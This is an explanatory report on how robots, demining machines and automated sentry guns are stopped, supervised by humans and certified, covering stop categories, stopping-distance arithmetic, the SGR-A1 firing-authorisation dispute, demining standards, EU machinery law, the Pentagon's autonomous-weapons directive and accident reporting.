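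In a category 0 stop, every joint of a robot arm brakes as hard as it can, so the arm may swing off its planned path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. One ABB controller performs a category 1 stop by braking with the arm's motors and cutting their power after about a second (*Protective stop and emergency stop*).

The standard, as quoted by the motor manufacturer JVL, requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, chosen through a risk assessment. Category 2 leaves the motor powered, so it suits a pause but not an emergency, when the motor could still respond to a faulty command.

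A separate standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015), requires that a single human action trigger the stop, that the stop work at all times and that it override every other function. The machine must stay stopped until a person resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. The stop must not create new hazards, and nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button.

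When the radio link to a remotely controlled machine is down, the stop button on the remote control can't work, so the watchdog has to stop the machine. A second button on the machine itself protects the mechanic in the workshop, but nobody can safely walk up to a working flail to press it.

ISO also forbids designers to use an emergency stop in place of other safeguards. For example, a manufacturer cannot leave the obstacle sensors off a patrol robot just because the guard has a stop button.

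### Stopping a flail

A heavy spinning shaft keeps turning after the power is cut. If a flail turning 400 times a minute slows evenly to rest over ten seconds (assumed figures), the hammers go round another 33 times. A brake that stops the shaft in two seconds reduces that to about seven. Schneider Electric's *Definitions BDDA250D* warns users of industrial drives to stay out of the working area until the machine has coasted to a stop.

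A category 1 stop is better for the flail, provided the brake also works after a power failure. The vehicle should stop no later than the flail, or its tracks will roll onto ground that the hammers have not treated.

### Stopping an arm that holds a load

A category 0 stop could swing the arm sideways into the bomb. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path, and then the brakes clamp the joints. The gripper must also hold on without power. ISO similarly notes that on factory machines, magnetic chucks, which grip the workpiece, may have to keep working during an emergency stop.

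The disrupter's firing circuit doesn't need time to slow down, so it should lose power at once. One button can therefore trigger a category 0 stop for the disrupter and a category 1 stop for the arm.

### Stopping a robot on legs

A walking humanoid falls over if it loses power, so neither category fits it well. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined this problem at Siemens with a Unitree G1 EDU that carried small cubes around a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres. A row of light beams, called a light curtain, guarded the open side. If somebody broke a beam, a safety controller automatically radioed the robot to stop, and the robot's balancing software brought it to a standstill on its feet.

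Such a stop has to be gentle enough not to topple the robot. If the command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to put that foot down first, which takes longer. The researchers measured 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for the robot's part of the stop.

The researchers also cut the robot's communications in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but with so few trials the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

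The paper's worst-case response time of 1.1 seconds also looks too short. The delays add up to that figure only if the radio message takes the measured 39 milliseconds. If it takes the full 192 milliseconds that the watchdog allows, the total is 1.27 seconds, close to the time measured in the slowest trial.

The standard formula for placing a light curtain multiplies the stopping time by a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, then adds an allowance for how far someone can reach through the beams before the curtain reacts. With a stopping time of 1.1 seconds, the curtain must stand at least 1.76 metres from the hazard, and with 1.3 seconds, at least 2.08 metres. If the robot is also walking towards the curtain, the distance must be greater.

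Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their stop to category 1. By the definitions above, it is category 2 for as long as the motors keep the robot balanced, and category 2 is not allowed for an emergency stop. Four-legged robots can avoid this problem more easily. Spot, for example, sits down by default and then powers off, which amounts to a category 1 stop.

Stopping a robot is much riskier at some moments than at others. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) recorded a G1 humanoid taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it and putting it down. They then simulated stops from many points in those recordings. In about 35 per cent of them, the robot hit something or fell. In the typical failure, it stayed on its feet but its upper body struck something as it moved into the stopping posture.

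The researchers trained software to predict these moments. On five new runs by the real robot, it correctly identified 94.1 per cent of the unsafe moments and 70.0 per cent of the safe ones. If 35 per cent of moments are unsafe, the software would raise a warning just over half the time, and about 4 per cent of the moments it classified as safe would be unsafe.

With a stricter setting, the warning software recognised over 99 per cent of unsafe moments in simulation. Sun and colleagues argue that this satisfies SIL 2, a recognised industrial safety level, but that is too generous because the figure covers predictions in one simulated task and leaves out faults in the sensors, the computer and the stopping software. In another simulation, higher ground friction cut the share of unsafe moments recognised from 89 to 75 per cent, which is worrying for a robot that walks from wet grass onto tarmac.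 Ding and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the warning software, later wrote that software of this kind cannot support certification by itself.

A patrol robot that works close to people is therefore easier to make safe if it has wheels rather than legs. If the owner insists on legs, people need to stay far enough away that it cannot fall on them.

### How far the machine travels before it stops

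A moving vehicle's stopping distance is:

D = v × total delay + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration. The first term is the distance covered before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance. For a remote stop, the total delay includes the video lag, the operator's reaction time and the time the command takes to reach the machine. An on-board stop avoids all three, so its delay is much shorter.

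A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared travels 0.56 metres while braking. If a remote stop has a delay of 1.5 seconds, the robot travels another 2.25 metres before braking begins, for a total of 2.8 metres. An on-board stop with a delay of 0.2 seconds reduces the total to 0.9 metres, including 0.3 metres before braking begins.

| Speed and braking | Remote stop, 1.5 s delay | On-board stop, 0.2 s delay |
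|---|---|---|
| 0.45 m/s, 2 m/s² (a slow mall robot) | 0.7 m | 0.1 m |
| 1.5 m/s, 2 m/s² | 2.8 m | 0.9 m |
| 1.5 m/s, 1 m/s² (mud) | 3.4 m | 1.4 m |
| 3 m/s, 2 m/s² | 6.8 m | 2.9 m |

In the remote stop at 1.5 metres a second, the robot covers 80 per cent of its stopping distance before it starts to brake. Brakes twice as strong would save 28 centimetres, while halving the delay would save 1.1 metres. The delay may be longer than the assumed 1.5 seconds. With two seconds of video lag and one second for everything else, the robot needs 5.1 metres to stop.

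The other person is usually moving too. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second covers 3.6 metres before the remote stop takes effect and the robot finishes braking, so the two need to be 6.4 metres apart when the danger appears. For the on-board stop, 2.4 metres is enough.

These distances show which hazards a person can realistically interrupt. The table assumes an attentive operator.

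| Hazard | Time available | What can prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol robot heading for a closed gate 20 m away | 13 seconds | The operator |
| Person walking towards a flail from 100 m away | About a minute | The operator |
| Child stepping out 1 m in front of a patrol robot | 0.7 seconds | An on-board stop, barely |
| Arm pressing too hard on a bomb | A fraction of a second | An automatic force limit |
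| Gun swinging 90 degrees towards its neighbour | 1.5 seconds at 60 degrees a second | An end-stop |
| Disrupter firing at the wrong moment | None after the shot | Prior authorisation and interlocks |
| Hammer flying off a flail | None | Shields and distance |

A person can interrupt a hazard that is visible and takes several seconds to develop. A faster hazard needs automatic protection, as the burst at Lohatla showed. The operator should still have a stop button for fast hazards, because the automatic protection may fail and a late stop can limit the damage.

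### How well people supervise

The formula assumes that the operator is looking at the right screen. If a guard looks at another robot for five seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels an extra 7.5 metres before it stops. A guard who has stopped expecting trouble may take much longer to react.

The user study *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compares when the robot gets into trouble with when operators of differing experience intervene. Each operator remotely watches a simulated tracked robot explore a tunnel, where the researchers have planned its failures, and may intervene once per mission. The time between failure and intervention is the delay that belongs in the stopping formula. But a volunteer who expects the robot to need help within minutes is probably more alert than a guard in the third week without an incident. Measuring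 the delay for rare events would require a longer test, with faults staged without warning during ordinary shifts.

The study also examines whether operators, especially novices, prefer a robot that requests help. Such a robot is useful because it can report a stuck track or a blocked camera that the guard would otherwise have to spot. But it cannot report dangers it fails to detect, and it most needs a supervisor for those.

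Overreliance on automation is harder to study in a laboratory, because trust builds up over months. Air defence crews have worked with automation for decades, so their experience can be studied instead. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues automated features in 28 air defence systems and examines cases in which such systems shot down the wrong aircraft. These include Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020, and friendly aircraft hit by American-made Patriot missiles.

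As the machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision. They had less to do, but in a crisis they had too much to understand in too little time. Bode and Watts conclude that an operator must know how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, understand the situation outside, and be able to question the system's choice. They consider thorough training necessary but not sufficient.

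The study examined cases selected because they had gone wrong, so it cannot show how often supervision fails, or whether people without the automation would have made fewer mistakes. It does give strong reason to doubt that a human with a button is always a safeguard. A guard who has approved a hundred correct alarms may approve the next one without looking, so prior authorisation can also become a formality. The control screen should show the guard the pictures and let the guard identify the object before it displays the software's classification.

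### Several robots for each person

Employers would like one guard to supervise many robots, and some recent figures look favourable. *HELP* (2026) describes a robot-training set-up in which two people typically supervise twelve robots. One walks the floor, resets the robots and flags any that are going wrong. The other only takes over robots remotely, when alerted by the colleague or by software that predicts trouble. This division of labour makes sense for a guardroom too, although one person on foot could not attend to robots spread along five kilometres of fence.

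*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that one operator with ten robots would be busy 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. The researchers timed a single robot on four handling tasks and multiplied the share of time it needed help by ten. On these figures, the operator would seem to have plenty of time to spare.

The average amount of help each robot needs does not show how long it may wait for the operator. On the most demanding task, handling a test tube, each robot needed 42 seconds of help in a run of 1,365 seconds. If ten robots call at random moments, the operator will already be busy for roughly three calls in ten. If each robot's help comes in one block, a robot that calls while another is being helped will wait about 21 seconds on average, and longer if a third is ahead of it. The paper states that its averages do not set an upper limit on simultaneous alerts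 or waiting times, and ten robots were not tested together.

Dividing interventions between operators can help. In *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026), 20 volunteers worked in pairs, one beside a nursing robot and the other at a distance. When the robot failed, software assigned one of them to interrupt their main task and help. It considered how well each had handled earlier failures and spread the recovery time between them.

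All these arrangements rely on a robot that can safely wait for help. One guard could look after ten patrol robots that stop by themselves and call when they are stuck, but could not reliably prevent ten robots from running into people, and should never hold a veto over several guns at once.

### Does the SGR-A1 need permission to fire?

The SGR-A1 is a fixed sentry gun developed for the Demilitarised Zone between the two Koreas. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) reports that it can spot people up to two miles away by day and one mile by night, issue spoken warnings and recognise some gestures of surrender. It can fire a light machine gun at targets up to 800 metres away. It detects targets automatically, but sources disagree on whether it can also fire automatically.

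The maker, Samsung Techwin, has denied that the robots can fire on their own. The company insisted in 2007 that a person must engage a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire". TribLive's *militaries growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* also reports the company's position that someone in a remote bunker must decide.

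The military's account is less detailed and comes second-hand. *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2014), a blog's copy of a news report, cites the Yonhap news agency, which quoted an unnamed military official on plans to deploy sentry robots after a trial in the DMZ. In this account, the robot alerts a command centre. An operator there who cannot identify an intruder over the robot's audio or video link can order it to fire. This is prior authorisation, but the test is alarmingly loose, since a lost soldier with a broken radio might also fail to identify himself.

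Among the critics, Human Rights Watch (2012) calls the gun a precursor to a fully autonomous weapon but says it fires "if a human grants the command". Velez-Green, who supports such weapons, makes the stronger claim that reliable reports show the gun can choose and fire at targets while a person can only stop it. He cites a study for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news outlets.

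He also quotes the project's leader, Myung Ho Yoo, who said in 2007 that the decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green infers that the robot must be able to make that decision. The inference relies heavily on the word "should", which could equally describe a design rule. He adds that admitting to an autonomous mode would be too damaging for either Samsung or South Korea. If so, their denials are weak evidence, but that does not show that the mode exists, and he concedes that no outsider can be sure.

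StrategyPage's *Robots Take Over the Danger Zone* (2007) may reconcile the accounts. It reports that software could in theory have decided when to fire machine-gun turrets of this kind, but nobody had yet let it. A gun may be able to fire on its own and still require human approval in normal use.

Another South Korean turret, the Super aEgis II, got such a requirement only after its initial design. According to *killer robots soldiers that never sleep* (2016), its operator must enter a password and then give a manual input before it can shoot. "It wasn't initially designed this way," said an engineer at the manufacturer, DoDAAM. If a manufacturer can add the requirement in software, someone can probably remove it, and TribLive reports that experts worried an operator could alter the Samsung gun in this way.

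Published evidence suggests that the SGR-A1 normally fires only with human approval, but it doesn't establish whether the gun also has an automatic mode. An inspector could settle the question by tracing the firing circuit to see whether it contains a switch that only a person can close by hand. If the computer can close every switch, human approval is only a setting, and the gun could be set to fire without it.

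### The case for and against a veto alone

Velez-Green makes the best case for letting such a gun fire unless somebody stops it. South Korea's troops must cover a 250-kilometre line, and Seoul is only 35 miles away. Waves of attackers or simultaneous crossings could overwhelm operators who must approve every shot, and a sniper could escape in the second that approval takes. A faster defence would make an attack less likely to succeed, which would help deter it. If the gun chose the wrong target, the operator could send a stop signal or switch it off by hand at the gun.

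The argument for letting a machine fire without a human's order is strongest where no human could react in time. StrategyPage notes that ships have long carried guns that fire at incoming missiles on the software's order for this reason. An intruder on foot is much slower. Someone running at 3 metres a second would need 13 minutes to get from two miles away to within the SGR-A1's range of 800 metres, or over four minutes from the night-time detection distance of one mile. Hills and fog shorten that time, and a sniper does not have to come so close, but in most cases an operator could look at the picture and decide whether to fire.

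Overload also weakens the veto. If attackers come too fast for an operator to approve each shot, the operator cannot review and cancel each one either, so the veto does not work in practice. Velez-Green acknowledges that a veto might not save the first people wrongly targeted, because the operator would be unlikely to foresee the mistake. At an assumed rate of 600 rounds a minute, the gun would fire 15 rounds during a 1.5-second delay.

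He answers that the DMZ contains no civilians, so anyone in range is presumably an enemy. But Dunnigan (2008), in *Humans 1, Technology 0*, lists refugees among those who try to cross. A lost friendly patrol would also be in danger. Dunnigan reports that South Korea halted plans to replace guards along parts of the zone after a year-long test, because the sensors were not sensitive or reliable enough and failed to detect people crossing.

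Suppose the gun's sensors produce five false alarms a night, as in the earlier patrol robot example, and the guard misses one in ten because of sleep, another task or a broken link. A gun that needs prior authorisation does nothing in those cases, but one that fires unless the guard vetoes it shoots at a fox, a branch or a colleague every second night on average. Switching the gun off whenever the link fails would prevent some of these shots, but it would also remove much of the veto's military advantage, since an attacker could disable the gun with a jammer.

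For a gun on a perimeter, requiring a guard's approval before it fires is a better rule than letting the guard veto a shot. Some attackers will get through when the guard is slow or the link is down, so the defenders also need soldiers or obstacles. A veto is good enough for a siren or a searchlight, because a false activation at worst disturbs people nearby.

### Who may halt work on a demining site

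Everyone on a demining site, including the medic and the newest deminer, should have the authority to stop the machine, because having to find a supervisor first would delay the stop. ISO's rule that nobody should have to weigh the consequences of pressing the stop button supports this. Most people on the site have no button, so a shouted or radioed "stop" must carry the same authority. If the call takes three seconds to reach the operator, a flail driving at 2 kilometres an hour moves another 1.7 metres.

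If two machines are at work, the crew also has to know which button stops which machine. ISO requires a clear link between each emergency stop and the machinery it covers. Matching numbers painted on the vehicle and its control unit would be enough, and the caller can use the same number on the radio.

Restarting should be much harder than stopping. The operator is under pressure to finish the lane, so the site supervisor should decide, after hearing from the person who called the stop. ISO's standard calls for an inspection of the machine before the reset. What else has to be in place depends on the reason for the stop:

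| Reason for the stop | Before the machine restarts |
|---|---|
| Somebody came too close | The supervisor has accounted for everyone and they are back at their safety distances |
| The control signal dropped out | The operator has tested the link and the emergency stop at the working distance |
| A mine damaged the machine | The crew has marked the spot, checked the tool for trapped explosives and repaired the damage |
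| Fire | The crew has found the cause and refilled the extinguishers |
| Injury | The casualty is in care, the medical team is ready again and investigators have recorded the scene |

The rule in the last row can keep a machine idle for days, because an ambulance crew that has left for the hospital cannot treat a second casualty. HMA Global SOPs also require a detailed report on every accident that involves explosives, even if nobody was hurt. The crew should photograph and measure the scene before anyone moves the machine, unless they have to move it to free a casualty.

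While the machine is stopped, the supervisor should hold the key that allows a restart. A mechanic who has to go in to the machine should carry that key, as a technician does with a disrupter's arming key.

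## Who approves these machines and learns from their accidents

A site supervisor decides whether a stopped machine may restart, but someone else must first decide whether it may work there. A national mine action authority usually approves demining machines, and armed forces approve their own guns. In the European Union, manufacturers of civilian patrol robots largely approve their own products.

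| | Demining machine | Civilian patrol robot in the EU | Armed guard system in the US military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests it | Testers working to national rules | The manufacturer, plus an outside body for some learning software | Military developers and testers |
| Who signs | The national authority | The manufacturer | The military, with senior Pentagon officials for some autonomous weapons |
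| What calls for a new test | A new tool, task or type of ground | An unplanned change that adds risk | Any later change to the system |
| What is voluntary | The international standard, until a country adopts it | Technical standards | The whole policy, for other countries |

### How a demining standard becomes binding

The United Nations issues the International Mine Action Standards (IMAS), and IMAS 09.50 covers mechanical demining. The standard is guidance, but it becomes binding when a country writes it into national rules or a donor makes it a condition of a contract. The national authority enforces the rules through accreditation, which is permission to work. An organisation needs accreditation for itself and, in countries such as Sri Lanka, for each machine.

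Sri Lanka's *Mechanical Demining* (2010), a national standard, requires a test of whether a demining machine suits its task and local conditions. An assessor must confirm that the machine is safe for the operator and everyone else on the site, and the organisation using it must write operating procedures for that machine. The standard also prohibits using machines that cannot be kept supplied and repaired in the country, which makes sense given how many of Ukraine's machines stand idle.

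Accreditation covers only certain tools, tasks and conditions. If a crew swaps a flail for a tiller or moves from sand to rock, the machine may need a new test. Testers can use the voluntary European agreement CWA 15044 for this. An update to the remote-control software does not change the tool, task or conditions, but it could change what the machine does when it loses its signal. The crew should repeat the stop and loss-of-signal tests after each update, even if the authority does not ask for them.

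The standard also defines how much risk may remain. In Sri Lanka, the top 15 centimetres of cleared land must contain no mine, fuze, detonator or piece of explosive larger than 15 millimetres. The task order can set another depth, but at the default depth a live mine 18 centimetres down would not breach the rule.

Countries adapt the international text, and their versions differ on whether people must search the ground after a machine has worked on it. Lebanon's *Mechanical Demining* (2020) requires a search wherever surveyors expect explosives. Sri Lanka's rules can waive the search after a survey by machine if the machine encountered no hazard and has proved effective against similar hazards in similar conditions. Sri Lanka's rules are also inconsistent, since they first state that demining machines are not clearance machines but later define a class of "mine clearance machines" that can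 sometimes make a further search unnecessary. Lebanon's rule is safer because a machine's pass without an explosion is weak evidence that the ground is clear.

A crew also needs to know which edition of IMAS 09.50 applies. In 2023, Hartley, Pechera and Logie reported in *IMAS* that the review board planned to revise the 2013 text that year or the next. The board also intended to set out the skills people need to work with demining machines. Its previous batch of changes had taken nearly two years. A revision has no force on a site until the national authority adopts it, so the crew should go by the edition named in its accreditation.

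Ukraine has aligned a state standard on releasing land with the IMAS, according to *State standardization now recognizes the use of UAV and satellite imagery*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. But attempts to bring the country's demining legislation into line with international standards have failed, according to Digi24's *Ucraina, presărată cu mine terestre la o scară nemaiîntâlnită*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. Deputy economy minister Ihor Bezkaravainyi explained that a new law would take away some state bodies' responsibilities and, in their view, their power.

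### The argument over remote driving

Health and safety standards in Ukraine often prohibit deminers from using vehicles with a driver on board. According to Digi24, Anda Riza, a unit commander at HALO Trust, calls this the charity's biggest challenge because remote control is much slower than driving from the cab, though she doesn't say how much slower. Oleksandr Liatsevych, the excavator operator who works from a steel cage, also noticed a big difference between the two. He struggled at first because he hadn't played many computer games as a child, according to The Straits Times.

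The safety reason for the rule is the danger of anti-tank mines. *Generic SOPs Chapter 7* records a fatal blast in 1993 that wrecked a T-55 tank, and a 2003 blast involving a remotely controlled machine that hurt nobody.

Slower clearance also harms people, because they live beside mined land for longer. But a remotely controlled machine that is slower than a driven one can still be much faster than a person. HALO is testing the DMR-7, a small tracked vehicle that blows soil away with compressed air while its operator stays somewhere safe. According to Digi24, it can dig in five minutes what takes up to 45 minutes by hand.

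A better rule might depend on where the machine stands. Sri Lanka's standard distinguishes intrusive machines, which work inside the hazardous area, from non-intrusive ones, which stand on safe ground and reach in with a tool. The standard allows a driver to sit in the armoured cab of a front-end loader, as long as the wheels stay on ground the bucket has already dug out. That driver is less likely to set off an anti-tank mine than a driver whose flail rolls over untreated soil.

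Ukraine could allow armoured cabs for machines working from cleared ground and keep remote control for the rest. The bucket may still set off a mine a few metres from the cab, so the regulator would need to know what blast the armour can withstand. It would also need HALO's figures on how much time the cab saves.

### What Ukraine's certification covers

Military robots go through a separate process. Ukraine's defence ministry certified 60 ground robots in 2025 and about 50 more in the first months of 2026, according to *Ministry of Defence has authorised deployment of 50 ground robots* (2026), carried by Censor.NET. These must be models rather than individual machines, because units had already received 1,028 robots through a single procurement marketplace. The report's mission figures run to May, so the ministry was certifying roughly ten models a month, up from five in 2025.

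The ministry names two of the approved machines: the NEO-1, a demining robot, and the Vepr, which carries supplies and wounded soldiers. It doesn't say what the certification tests, what counts as a pass or how many models failed. The ministry calls the Vepr "battle-tested". That is some reason to expect it to cope with mud and frost, but combat use is a poor substitute for tests that deliberately cut its radio link or break a wire in its stop circuit.

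The certificate permits military use of the NEO-1 but does not show that the machine can prepare farmland to a humanitarian standard, which is assessed through accreditation.

Changes after certification are another problem. The marketplace robots cost an average of about 474,000 hryvnias. If the Da Vinci Wolves pay a typical price for theirs, the equipment their workshop adds to each new robot is worth about a seventh of that. A heavier battery or a new radio can change how a robot brakes and what it does when it loses its signal, so a robot at the front may behave differently from the certified version. Retesting every modified robot would be unworkable in wartime, but a workshop could check the stopping distance and the watchdog in a few minutes.

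### Rules for a patrol robot

ISO 15817, *Earth-moving machinery* (2012), covers the remote control of excavators, loaders and similar machines, so it suits demining machines built from them. All powered movement must stop if the signal, the power supply or an interlock fails, or if the operator is not working the controls. When the signal returns, the machine must stay still until the operator deliberately resets it. Only one control box may operate the machine at a time, and a coloured light and a sound must warn people nearby that it is under remote control. ISO has since confirmed the 2012 text.

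The standard covers only earth-moving machines and excludes autonomous control, so it does not apply to a patrol robot that drives itself. Excluding autonomous control makes sense, because some of the requirements do not suit a machine that can drive by itself. For example, a machine must stop moving when it loses its signal. A robot that retraces its route to regain the signal would break this rule, although going back may be the right response along a quiet fence. Another ISO standard, ISO 17757, covers autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, but not patrol robots.

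In the EU, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery fills much of this gap. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Annex III requires autonomous mobile machinery to work in an enclosed, protected zone, to have devices that detect people and obstacles, or both. A patrol robot in a public car park has no enclosure, so it has to rely on detection.

The annex also requires a supervisory function that lets a supervisor remotely stop the robot, start it and move it to a safe position, and that alerts the supervisor when a dangerous situation calls for intervention. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive. That appears to rule out a robot that finishes its round after losing contact with the guardroom.

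For most machines, the manufacturer does the testing, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Technical standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer that follows one the EU recognises for this purpose can presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

An outside body must assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. Manufacturers can dispute whether this includes a person detector trained once and then left unchanged. They can avoid the question by using conventional laser scanners to stop the robot and learned software only to raise alarms.

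Changes to a robot already in use can also trigger a new assessment. The regulation defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that requires further protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. A security firm that bolts a tall camera mast to its robot could take on these duties without realising it, because the mast might make the robot tip over. The original assessment should already cover the manufacturer's planned updates.

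The regulation does not cover weapons or machinery specially designed for military or police purposes. A police force that buys an ordinary commercial patrol robot should still get a machine that meets the civilian rules, but if it orders a model specially designed for police use, it has to write safety requirements into the contract.

### What the Pentagon requires of an armed system

Directive 3000.09, a US military policy, is the best-known set of rules for autonomous weapons. Its January 2023 edition requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not set those levels or require a person to approve each shot, so it does not automatically forbid a gun that fires unless a guard vetoes the shot.

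The directive requires developers to verify the hardware and software and to test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it. After later changes, testers must check that the safety features still work. The controls must be understandable to trained operators, show the weapon's state and provide clear ways to switch functions on and off.

Some weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

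A gun does not need this senior review if it engages only targets selected by an operator and has no autonomous mode. A supervised system that defends a base against incoming missiles is also exempt. But a gun that selects and shoots people does need the review, even with a guard watching. If the US military bought a gun like the SGR-A1, whether it had an automatic mode, which is disputed for the SGR-A1, would help decide who had to approve it.

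The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The Pentagon can amend or cancel its directive without a vote in Congress, so a contractor should check which edition is in force.

The directive does not bind other countries. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires most of them to check whether using a new weapon would be lawful. But each country reviews its own weapons, and outsiders rarely see the results.

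### The UN talks

A treaty could set a common minimum standard, but governments have not agreed that it should be binding. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will develop the text and recommend whether to make it legally binding.

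The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. More than 100 states wanted a new treaty, according to LB.ua, which lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would have accepted a protocol. Russia obstructed tighter limits, and the United States did not support binding rules. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto.

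Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Nakamitsu is right that the mandate leaves the possibility open, but it gives states that oppose binding rules no reason to change their position.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrictions on the rest. The ban would cover a perimeter gun that picks out and shoots intruders unless a guard stops it, but would probably allow one that a guard aims and fires.

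### Who can read the accident reports

Approval should improve as testers learn from accidents, which is easier when they can read accident reports. Demining is unusually open about its accidents. Andy Smith, a British specialist, collected reports in the Database of Demining Accidents (DDAS), which James Madison University in Virginia took over in 2019. The university's *Humanitarian Demining Accident and Incident Database* contains uncensored reports with the names removed, searchable by year, country and activity, including mechanical excavation and missed mines. The oldest records date from the 1970s.

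DDAS's *Database of accidents in demining* also includes cases where explosives were found on land already declared safe, even if nobody was hurt. These cases are direct evidence of residual risk, which a list of injuries would mostly miss. A separate standard, IMAS 10.60, covers how organisations investigate and report accidents. Its first edition dates from 2001, and the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining began work on a second in 2019, according to Evans's *International Mine Action Standard 10.60 Safety & Occupational Health* (2021).

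The database is incomplete because it depends on organisations choosing to submit their reports. It contains few military accidents, since armies rarely release theirs. A list of accidents also cannot give an accident rate without the hours worked. If the database held 20 accidents with machines and 200 with hand tools, but people had spent 50 times as many hours using hand tools, the accident rate for machines would be five times as high.

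For the same reason, the DDAS site goes too far in concluding that the recurrence of common causes proves beyond reasonable doubt that deminers are not learning from accidents. They may well not be learning, but the most common causes could stay the same while all accidents became rarer. The site's criticism of other databases is more convincing. Clerks who don't understand an accident reduce it to ticked boxes, which leaves out the details that would help prevent the next one.

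The public learns about accidents with bomb-disposal and patrol robots mainly from news reports and manufacturers' statements, as in the cases of the toddler at the Stanford Shopping Center and the Talon robots damaged by bombs. The open database of robot flaws records security weaknesses rather than injuries.

Secrecy is an even bigger problem with weapons. If the South African army had known about the earlier pin failure abroad, it could have inspected its guns before the exercise at Lohatla.

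A useful report on a patrol robot accident would include the software version, the sensor records, what the guard did and how many hours the whole fleet had run. Manufacturers have reasons to withhold this information, because it could help someone sue them and the video may show passers-by. The demining database already removes names to protect privacy. Fear of lawsuits is harder to overcome when reporting is voluntary, so regulators could make publication a condition of approval.
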